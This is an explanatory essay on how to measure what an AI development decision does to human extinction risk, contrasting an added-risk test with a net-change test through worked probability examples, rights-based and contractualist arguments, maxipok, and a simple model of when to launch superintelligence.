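# Net change in risk, added risk and the choice of baseline in decisions about AI

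## Two ways to count what a decision does to extinction risk

Added risk and net change in risk are two measures of how a decision affects the probability of human extinction. Added risk is the danger that arises through an actor's own conduct or products. Net change in risk is the difference between the total danger, from every source, if the actor goes ahead and the total danger if it does something else. The two measures can give opposite results, and often do for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might cause human extinction and might also help people prevent it.

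Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a more powerful AI model, and its analysts estimate a 2% chance that the model would cause human extinction this century. They put the risk of extinction from all other dangers, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 6% over the same period if nobody trains the model. If the model does not cause extinction, it would cut that 6% to 3%, perhaps by speeding up vaccine design. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with other figures. If the company trains the model, humanity has to survive both the model and the other dangers, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95.1%. The total risk is then about 4.9% if the company trains the model, compared with 6% if it does not.

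An opponent who says that training adds a 2% risk of extinction and a supporter who says that it lowers the total risk are both right. They could agree on every figure in the analysis and still disagree about whether the company should go ahead.

### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

"Risk" has more than one technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk distinguishes the probability of an unwanted event from the event's expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, commonly the number of deaths. A 2% chance that all eight billion people die is a risk of 2% in the first sense and of 160 million expected deaths in the second. In the second sense, that gamble is as large a risk as the certain death of 160 million people, although only the gamble could end the species. Both measures in the company's dispute use the first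 sense.

Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out within a stated period. The period is essential because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down. Over an unlimited future, the probability is 100% and no decision can change it. Greaves counts only early or premature extinction as catastrophic, and stating a period, as in "2% this century", is one way to make "early" precise.

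Existential risk is a wider idea than extinction risk. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, in which humans survive, perhaps in large numbers. In an interview with Andy Fitch, his examples were a ruined environment that permanently reduces people to foraging and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and keeps it. Because the loss must be permanent, Ord excludes even a new dark age if humanity could eventually recover.

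Judging a decision by extinction risk rather than existential risk can change the verdict. If an AI system lowered the chance of nuclear war by giving one government unbreakable control over all the others, extinction risk might fall while existential risk rose.

AI companies write about a third category, catastrophic risk, and define it very differently. In its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic applies the term to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt any statute's definition. OpenAI uses two numerical thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's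 own standard, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

All of these thresholds are far below extinction. Extinction would involve more than 50 deaths, so the chance that a model causes extinction cannot exceed the chance that it contributes to a disaster of at least that size. If a company estimates a low chance of the smaller disaster, its estimate for extinction must therefore be at least as low. But a high estimate gives little information about extinction, because nearly all of the estimated risk may come from incidents that kill hundreds or thousands.

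### How a small yearly risk accumulates

Many dangers have no date attached. An asteroid might strike in any year, and so might a nuclear war begin. Analysts describe such a danger by its hazard: the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. When the hazard stays constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so

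probability of extinction within *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which for small *h* is close to 1 − e^(−*hT*).

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. The total is slightly less than 10% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

The best-known table of such figures comes from climate economics. The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, held that the only sound ethical reason to give less weight to the welfare of people in the distant future was that they might never exist. Its yearly discount on future welfare was therefore a yearly probability of extinction, and the review calculated what several values would imply.

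| Yearly hazard | Extinct within 10 years | Extinct within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5% | 13.9% | 77.7% |

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years works well in the top row but fails in the bottom one, where a hundred years at 1.5% would give an impossible 150%.

The *Stern Review* used 0.1% a year in its later analysis but said even that seemed high, since a species that had always faced such a risk would be remarkably lucky to still exist. By the formula, a constant hazard of 0.1% a year over the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed would leave a chance of survival smaller than one in 10^86. But this argument limits only the dangers that people have always faced, so a long record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes is poor evidence about engineered pandemics. Ord told Fitch that the risks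 humanity poses to itself overtook the natural ones only in the twentieth century, with the atomic bomb.

When the hazard changes over time, the total risk also depends on when it changes, and the sum of the yearly hazards replaces *hT* in the calculation. For example, if a technology cuts the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.02%, the risk over a century is about 4.3% if the technology arrives after 30 years and about 6.6% if it arrives after 60. The same protection prevents less risk the later it comes, which is the basis of the argument that delaying AI can harm safety as well as help it.

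### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody tries to deflect asteroids, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Its clearest example of a transition risk is AI. The danger begins only when people start the transition, and the length of the transition does not in general determine the size of the danger. People therefore have a reason to end a state risk as soon as they can, but no general reason to hurry or postpone a transition.

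The entry also suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are the much larger group. This reasoning is shaky because nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet the danger from them builds up year after year, like the danger from asteroids.

Bostrom (2026) illustrates the trade-off between the two kinds of risk with a medical case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of death each day, which adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds the patient may gain many years. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will soon be available, though the patient could die of the disease in the meantime.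 Bostrom's calculations concern the life expectancy of people now alive rather than extinction alone, but the same reasoning applies to extinction risk.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, launching superintelligence today carries a 2% risk of extinction, and a successful launch removes every other danger. Waiting ten years would then expose humanity to a background risk of about 1%. The delay would improve humanity's chances of survival only if safety work in that decade cut the launch risk from 2% to about 1% or less. If the background risk were ten times smaller, a cut to 1.9% would be enough.

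This argument depends largely on the assumption that a successful launch ends the danger. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, assumes instead that people who accept one extinction risk for its benefits will go on to accept another. The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times in a row for a million dollars a round, where no prize is worth having because the player is almost certain to die. One reader replied that success with advanced AI would not be just another round, because it promises lasting safety with no further rounds to play. Bostrom also rejects the comparison to roulette and prefers a comparison to surgery.

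Neither picture neatly fits a company's decision about its next model. Bostrom allows that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than in a single launch, though he expects his reasoning to still hold in that case. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk, ten models would carry a total risk of about 18%, and thirty-five would carry more than 50%. Such a series is much more like a state risk than a single operation. The comparison to surgery fits the company's decision only if some model in the series reduces the other dangers and makes further gambles unnecessary before too many rounds have passed.

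### The two tests

One measure in the company's dispute, *added risk*, is the probability that an actor's own conduct or products cause a catastrophe, here extinction, with nothing subtracted for dangers the actor removes elsewhere. In the example it is 2%, even though in some of the futures where the model kills everyone, a pandemic would have done so anyway.

*Net change in risk* is the total probability of catastrophe if the actor performs the act, minus the total probability under a stated baseline:

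net change in risk = P(catastrophe, given the act) − P(catastrophe, given the baseline).

A *baseline* is the alternative course of events with which one compares the act. The supporter's baseline was a century in which nobody trains the model, and the net change was 4.9% − 6%, a fall of about 1.1 percentage points. Other baselines, such as the present course of AI development or a world in which rivals carry on, can give different answers. By the same formula, if the added risk is 2%, the supporter has to show that the model would bring the other dangers down from 6% to below about 4.1% for the total to fall.

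Each measure becomes a test when someone uses it to make the decision. Under an added-risk test, the company may not train the model if the danger it creates is too high. Under a net-change test, it may train the model if the total danger ends up lower than it would otherwise have been. People sometimes mix the two. *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls for a line to be drawn now against any further risk of extinction, which sounds like an added-risk test with a limit of zero, but it makes an exception for AI that would "convincingly lower the overall risk", which is a net-change test. Anthropic has moved from added risk towards net change. In its earlier policy, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the current version, it says that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together.

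Every available choice carries some risk, because a world that forgoes superintelligence still faces its other dangers. Bostrom therefore denies that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". This does not settle which test is right, because those who create a danger might be responsible for all of it or only for the net change they make to total risk.

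## The added-risk test: judging the danger an actor creates

People who apply the added-risk test to AI disagree about how much danger an actor may create, and they use at least three versions of the test.

Under the *zero-risk version*, an act is permissible only if it adds no risk at all. The title of the Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* comes close to stating this. So does a 2023 Nautilus essay by the philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who write that with such high stakes it is unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" in human control of AI. They also hold that even mathematical proofs give only probabilistic confidence, so nobody could meet their standard if it were taken literally.

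Under the *threshold version*, an act is permissible only if its added risk does not exceed a stated limit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) recommends borrowing this rule from other high-risk industries, where a developer must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked governments to set a limit for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The columnist Tanit Koch, in *Germansplaining*, gives Russell's limit for extinction as 1 in 100 million, while heads of AI companies estimate the risk at roughly 1 in 10. With eight billion people alive, even Russell's limit amounts to 80 expected deaths.

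Under the *consent version*, an act that adds risk is permissible only if the people it exposes have agreed. What this version permits depends heavily on whether all of them must agree or a majority is enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is less than everyone's agreement, and the statement also requires scientific consensus on safety, so it combines the consent version with something like a threshold.

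The company in the earlier example, whose model adds a 2% risk of extinction, fails the zero-risk version and any strict threshold. It passes the consent version only if people agree to the gamble. The fall in total risk from 6% to about 4.9% does not change these results.

### The argument from rights

The usual defence of the test appeals to people's rights. It has four premises:

1. Each person has a claim that others not expose them to a risk of death.
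2. Anyone who adds a risk of human extinction exposes everyone to a risk of death.
3. The people at risk have not consented.
4. Benefits to some people do not cancel the claims of the others.

If all four are true, a developer that adds a risk of extinction wrongs everyone alive, even if the danger never materialises.

A right not to be exposed to risk goes further than a right not to be killed, because someone can violate it without hurting anybody. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, David McCarthy (1997) defends the view that we have such a right, which he calls the Risk Thesis. He argues that it explains why nobody may play Russian roulette on a stranger or expose her to high levels of radiation for no particular reason, and why her consent to the radiation would change that judgment. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work he builds on, rejected the thesis, partly because it implies that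 every passing driver infringes somebody's rights. In "Imposing Risks", she also found it hard to say what is wrong with judging acts by their actual consequences alone, though she did not endorse that view.

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a case against judging acts by their actual consequences. An engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport, and the bridge happens to hold. Judged by actual consequences, she acted rightly. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the standard would not have helped her when she had to decide. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing risk is wrong because it takes away safe options. Someone who hides traps in a field takes away safe paths across it even if nobody ever steps in a trap. On this account, a risk of extinction leaves no one with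 a safe option.

The premises about exposure and consent are easier to defend. Extinction kills everyone alive at the time, so a 2% risk of extinction gives each of them a 1 in 50 chance of dying that way. Hansson reports that the limits regulators and others most often propose for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so the risk from the company's model would be 20,000 times the stricter limit. A person who subscribes to a chatbot has not consented to a risk of extinction, and many of those at risk have never used one.

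Most of the dispute is about whether benefits can cancel the claim. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, for an expected total of ten deaths. Sending him in minimises expected deaths, but Hansson argues that a rational manager may refuse to do so because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

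Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, supports a similar conclusion. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they compare objections one person at a time rather than adding them together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives the example of killing a man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. On this view, killing him is wrong because his objection is stronger than any one of theirs.

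Contractualists disagree about how to extend this to risk, as Endörfer's air travel example shows. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualists discount the injury by its probability, which leaves each person with a very weak objection, so the planes may fly. *Ex post* contractualists reason that about ten people will almost certainly be hurt and that each will have a full-strength objection, so the planes must stay on the ground.

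Extinction risk does not fit this pattern, because either everyone dies or nobody does. A 2% risk will most probably harm no one, so the harm is not "foreseeable" in Endörfer's sense, and even an ex post contractualist might discount a person's objection to it. The discounted objection is still very strong, because it concerns a 1 in 50 chance of death and every living person can raise it.

But every living person may also have an objection to the alternative. In the air travel case, one group gets the benefits and another bears the risk. In the company's example, the same people bear the 2% risk and receive the protection, and each person's chance of dying in an extinction falls from 6% to about 4.9%. Because nobody is sacrificing some people for others, the fourth premise adds little to the objection to the company, which then rests mainly on its failure to get consent.

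### Russian roulette

Russell made the best-known comparison for this objection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Hunt and Yampolskiy had used the same image in 2023, arguing that even a safer form of AI amounts to "playing Russian roulette with humanity—but with a live round in almost every chamber".

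These comparisons imply very different odds. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, and five bullets give 83%. Hunt and Yampolskiy expect the worse odds because they believe controlling a self-improving AI is impossible in principle. Some people inside the industry give figures nearer to a single bullet. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. These estimates cover AI as a whole, so to apply the added-risk test to one company, an analyst would need to know how much of the danger comes from that company's own conduct and products.

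The comparison with Russian roulette also raises the question of intentions. McCarthy discusses a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the man instead got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers, the risk and benefit would be the same, yet many people think that only the roulette would be wrong. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the man's intentions. An AI company that does not want anyone to die is like the driver in this respect, so the word "roulette" makes its intentions sound worse than they are. Still, good intentions would not excuse a Sunday drive that had a one-in-ten chance of killing Jones.

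None of the three versions handles this pair of cases well. The zero-risk version forbids both the drive and the roulette, while a threshold above one in a million permits both. Under the consent version, Jones could stop the drive by saying no.

### Vaccines and surgery

Medical cases help distinguish the role of consent from that of the size of the risk. Suppose a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and fully protects the rest against a disease that would otherwise kill one person in a thousand. The zero-risk version would forbid doctors to give it, even though it would cut each recipient's risk of death about a thousandfold. The consent version would let doctors vaccinate anyone who agreed, as most people would expect.

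A compulsory programme is harder to judge. If the disease kills only one in ten million healthy young adults, vaccination makes them less safe for the sake of others. Advanced AI resembles a compulsory programme because nobody can opt out of an extinction risk.

Suppose that, as in the company's example, an operation carries a 2% risk of death but would lower a patient's total risk from 6% to 4.9%. A surgeon who performed it on a competent patient without her consent would wrong her, even if she survived and her chances had improved. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery in terms of the odds, but a surgeon also needs the patient's consent.

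Surgeons operate on unconscious patients in emergencies. McCarthy describes a similar case, in which a man takes some of an absent neighbour's medicine because he will die without it. The neighbour has plenty and is hard to reach, so the man may take it, though he owes compensation afterwards. McCarthy concludes that when infringing a right would do enough good, the person infringing it should normally ask permission first, but does not always need to receive it, and need not ask if asking would be unduly burdensome.

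A company cannot ask eight billion people one by one for their consent. But governments and international bodies can put the question to the public, whereas a surgeon cannot ask a patient in a coma. Political consent would still leave out children and people without a vote, and one country's voters cannot consent on behalf of people in another.

### The paralysis objection

Philosophers mainly object to a right against risk because it would stop people from doing almost anything. Even driving to work or using a kitchen appliance puts others at risk, since the brakes may fail or a short circuit may burn down the neighbour's house. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues that the right must be qualified because it would otherwise drastically restrict everyone's freedom. Requiring actual consent does not solve the problem because, as Hansson points out, any resident could then veto all driving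 in town and the drivers could veto the resident's coal fire, which would leave "a society of stalemates".

Applying the test only to extinction risk partly answers this objection, because driving to work does not endanger the species. But the zero-risk version would still rule out much useful work, because nobody can show that the work adds no risk at all. Research on dangerous viruses might slightly increase the risk of a pandemic, and even a study of how to control AI might help someone build a more dangerous system.

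McCarthy answers the paralysis objection with a sliding scale. The greater the risk to a person, the more good must come of imposing it, and some risks are so great that in normal circumstances no amount of good is enough. The pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies a one-in-a-million risk, and speeding may be acceptable to get a critically injured person to hospital. McCarthy also holds that people who impose risks owe compensation, which in most cases they need to pay only if the harm occurs. Compensation after the harm is impossible for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A company could in principle pay everyone in advance, but it would have to know the probability of extinction to set the amount.

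Hansson keeps the right but asks when other considerations override it. He allows people to exchange risks, because simpler rules permit too much or too little. If a risk were acceptable whenever someone's benefit outweighed it, one person could be made to suffer for another's gain. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, Hansson could stop strangers from driving in Stockholm, because their trips don't benefit him. Under an exchange, each driver endangers the others and gains from being free to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when a person lives near a factory whose product she never uses but buys goods from a distant factory that pollutes someone else's air.

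A system of exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of shared risk-taking that leaves her better off.

Under this rule, a company could not defend a 2% risk of extinction by pointing to the total benefit. It would have to show that each person at risk benefits from the arrangement and receives a fair share of the gains. Protection from pandemics would help its case because everyone would receive it. The case would be weaker if a few companies kept most of the profit and control while everyone bore the danger. There is also little exchange of risks, since few people outside the industry expose AI developers to anything comparable. Hansson's rule also needs a baseline, because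 whether an arrangement benefits someone depends on the alternative it is compared with.

### Thresholds and many actors

A threshold is a simpler way to avoid paralysis, but it is hard to say where to set it or why there should be one. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that in the rights tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, he saw no basis within that tradition for treating some probabilities of harm as too small to count. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a great harm differs from a small harm, but still concludes that the threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

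A limit on the risk to each person can also miss risks that one actor spreads over many people. In an example of McCarthy's, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or pour it into a river, which gives a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each. Under a limit between those two figures, he may use the river but not the pond, even though the expected number of deaths is 1 for the river and 0.00001 for the pond.

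For AI there is a further difficulty, because many actors may each impose a small risk on the same people. Suppose that the limit is a 0.5% risk of extinction per developer and that twenty developers each reach it. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%.

All twenty developers have complied, and together they have imposed a 9.5% risk, nineteen times the limit. The total would be lower if the risks overlapped, for example if all the developers relied on the same flawed safety method and their systems failed in the same circumstances. If the limit applied to each model separately, one developer could impose the same 9.5% risk by releasing twenty models that each carry an independent 0.5% risk.

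To keep the joint risk from twenty independent developers at 0.5%, a regulator would have to limit each to about 0.025% and lower that limit whenever another developer joined. Whether a given developer's conduct is acceptable would then depend partly on what the others do, which the simple threshold version leaves out.

### Who imposes the risk, and with what permission

The added-risk test still captures facts that a figure for total risk leaves out. Hansson contrasts the noun "risk" with the verb "to risk". In debates over nuclear energy, supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned the act of risking an unlikely but calamitous accident. The two sides could agree on the probability of an accident and still disagree about whether anyone had the right to impose that risk.

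A 2% risk of extinction from an asteroid adds as much to the total as a 2% risk from a company's model, but the asteroid wrongs nobody. The company chose for people who could have refused, and they can demand that it justify the risk to them or stop. On McCarthy's account, if the company has no adequate justification, others may use proportionate force to stop it, and a government that follows proper procedures may punish it. Russell's charge of dereliction depends on governments having a duty to protect their citizens from people who impose such a risk without permission. The size of the total risk alone cannot establish that anyone has done so.

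## The net-change test: judging the total risk that remains

If human survival is all that matters, it makes no difference whether people die from an asteroid, a pandemic or a company's AI model. Supporters of the net-change test start from this thought, so they compare total risks without considering who created a danger or whether anyone agreed to it.

In its weaker form, the test permits any act that leaves the total risk below the baseline. The stronger form requires people to choose whichever available act leaves the total lowest. The company in the earlier example passes the weaker form, with a total of about 4.9% against a baseline of 6%. But suppose that two more years of safety work would bring the total down to 4%. Training now would still pass the weaker form, but the stronger form would require the company to wait.

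### Maxipok

The stronger form is close to "maxipok", Bostrom's rule in *Existential Risks* (2002) of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and he accepted that they have other moral aims too. He gave priority to avoiding existential disasters because he thought they were fairly likely and would be enormously bad.

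Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. No act removes all existential risk, so every act has disaster as its worst outcome. Maximin would then favour whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near. Maxipok avoids this result because it compares acts by their probability of disaster.

This kind of reasoning can justify even an attack on another country. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom, and that others will soon be able to use the technology to make self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere, before defences can be developed. He argues that if some countries refuse controls and persuasion fails, other states may attack them, using no more force than necessary. In his view, preventing humanity's destruction matters more than the usual rule against violating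 a country's sovereignty.

Critics object that maxipok leaves out too much. In *Against Maxipok*, the research group Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential disaster, maxipok favours the world government. But the status quo has the higher expected value, because a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a certain 95% of it. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that maxipok is a heuristic, so critics should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules, rather than whether it is false. That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but a company that used maxipok to justify a particular launch would still have to show that the launch was not one of the cases where the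 rule gives a bad answer.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Total risk can depend on the order in which technologies arrive, even if they all eventually arrive. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) compares superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both.

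Suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 5% risk of extinction when they arrive, but that superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology if it came first. The total risk is then 5% with superintelligence first and 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%, with nanotechnology first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by helping people copy human minds onto computers, which some might consider a better route to superintelligence than AI. He concluded in 2003 that people would probably minimise the overall risk by developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

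This conclusion assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence. If they never built it, nanotechnology would be the only risk and the total would again be 5%. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a course project from 2022, objects that moving AI ahead of other technologies leaves less time to make it safe. If having less time raised the risk from superintelligence from 5% to 10%, building it first would no longer reduce the total.

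People could also change the order by slowing the other technologies. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. If governments could hold back nanotechnology until superintelligence was ready, humanity would face only the 5% risk and nobody would need to rush.

*Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied a simple model to a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. It found that faster progress in AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. A survey from one conference is weak evidence, but the result shows that people could believe AI was dangerous and still have reason to want it sooner.

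### A model of when to launch

A simple model shows how to balance the danger of launching too early against the danger of waiting. Let *b* be the background hazard, the yearly probability of extinction from everything except AI. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that launching superintelligence after *t* years would cause extinction. Assume for now that a successful launch ends all other danger. Humanity then has to get through *t* years of background risk, which has probability e^(−*bt*), and then through the launch, which has probability 1 − *p*(*t*). So

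probability of survival = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost, per year, is *b* × (1 − *p*): the chance that a background danger strikes, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. The benefit comes from safety work. If the launch risk falls at a proportional rate *r* per year, waiting reduces it by *r* × *p* per year. People should keep waiting while the benefit exceeds the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

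*r* × *p* = *b* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *b* / (*r* + *b*).

Setting the derivative of the survival probability to zero gives the same answer.

Suppose the launch risk falls by 5% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, people should launch once the launch risk is down to 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. With a background hazard of 0.01% a year, they should wait until it is down to about 0.2%. If the launch risk starts at 10%, the wait is about 33 years with the higher hazard and about 78 years with the lower one. The table gives the total risk over a century for several launch dates.

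| Launch date | Total risk if *b* = 0.1% | Total risk if *b* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After 10 years | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| After 33 years | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| After 50 years | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| After 78 years | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| No launch this century | 9.5% | 1.0% |

With the higher hazard, launching now is slightly more dangerous than going without superintelligence for the whole century, so it fails the net-change test against that baseline. Launching after 33 years passes easily. With the lower hazard, even the best launch date is barely safer than not launching, and the benefit would come mostly in later centuries. Over an unlimited future, a constant background hazard makes extinction certain, so in the model, launching eventually is always better than never launching, even if the launch risk never falls below 99%.

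The formula agrees with a model Binder published in 2021. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here has to mean the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, which grows at a proportional rate of *rp*/(1 − *p*). Setting that rate equal to *b* gives the same threshold. If the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1%, the risk would reach the threshold of about 1% after about 23 years.

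Because the threshold depends on *b*, reducing the risk of pandemics or nuclear war also lowers the amount of AI risk people should accept. Cutting the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the acceptable launch risk from 2% to 0.2%. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) argues similarly, though without a formula, that a risky launch looks most attractive to people in desperate circumstances, so improving the human condition generally is one way to reduce AI risk.

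The answer also depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts with a launch risk of 50% and assumes that it falls by one percentage point a year. A year's delay is then worthwhile unless background dangers add more than about 1% a year, so people should usually wait until the launch is almost perfectly safe. One reader doubted that moving from 50% to 49% would take as long as moving from 2% to 1%. If the risk instead fell by 5% of its current level each year, a year's work would remove about 2.5 percentage points from a risk of 50%, but only 0.1 from a risk of 2%. Waiting would eventually stop being worthwhile because the remaining problems would take so long to solve.

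A government that cares mainly about its own survival would use a different *b*. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then under the formula it should launch once the risk falls to about 17%, while humanity as a whole should wait for 2%. Sharing a safety technique with such a government could backfire. *Notes on risk compensation* describes how people may respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, as drivers largely did when cars became safer, according to a 1975 study by Peltzman. A technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 15% might similarly lead the government to launch at once. But with the risk falling by 5% a year, it would have reached the government's threshold in under four years anyway, so sharing the technique would do harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

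### If success does not end the danger

The model assumes that a successful launch removes every other risk. A reader of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* questioned the same assumption there. The author replied that it followed almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the goals people intend) would pose little danger itself and would be powerful enough to reduce the other dangers. Another reader answered that governments whose interests conflicted with the system's might go to war against it.

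*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues against the "all or nothing" view that if people succeed in aligning AI, they can use it to solve all their other problems. It predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of technological development into a much shorter time. Some of the new technologies could be weapons, and people would have less time to prepare for them.

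One change to the model allows for this. Let *c* be the yearly hazard that remains after a successful launch, including any danger from AI itself, and measure survival over a fixed period such as a century. The threshold becomes

*p* = (*b* − *c*) / (*r* + *b* − *c*).

Only the hazard that a launch would remove gives people a reason to hurry. If a launch would halve a background hazard of 0.1%, the acceptable launch risk falls from 2% to about 1%, and the wait for the risk to fall to that level from 10% grows from 33 years to 46. If the hazard remaining after launch (*c*) is as large as the background hazard (*b*), no launch date lowers the total risk, however safe the launch becomes.

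The economist Charles Jones treats AI as a lasting danger of this kind. In his model, as *'The AI Dilemma'* explains it to non-economists, people decide how long to leave AI on. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but there is a fixed risk of extinction each year. A successful launch doesn't end the danger, so the total risk always grows the longer AI is left on.

A series of launches can create the same problem. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save people from them. The model happens to give the same threshold when the background hazard is 0.1% and launch risk falls by 5% a year, but that threshold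 applies to one launch that ends the danger. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model, because the risks would accumulate.

### If safety work needs the finished system

In the basic model, safety work proceeds at the same rate whether or not superintelligence exists. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once developers have the real system, because they could then run it under controlled conditions, study how it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

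Suppose *r* is 2% a year while researchers have only weaker systems, and 50% a year for the first two years after they have the finished system. Those two years would cut a launch risk of 10% to about 3.7%. Without the finished system, the same reduction would take fifty years. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting two years would add about 0.2% in extinction risk, while waiting fifty years would add nearly 5%.

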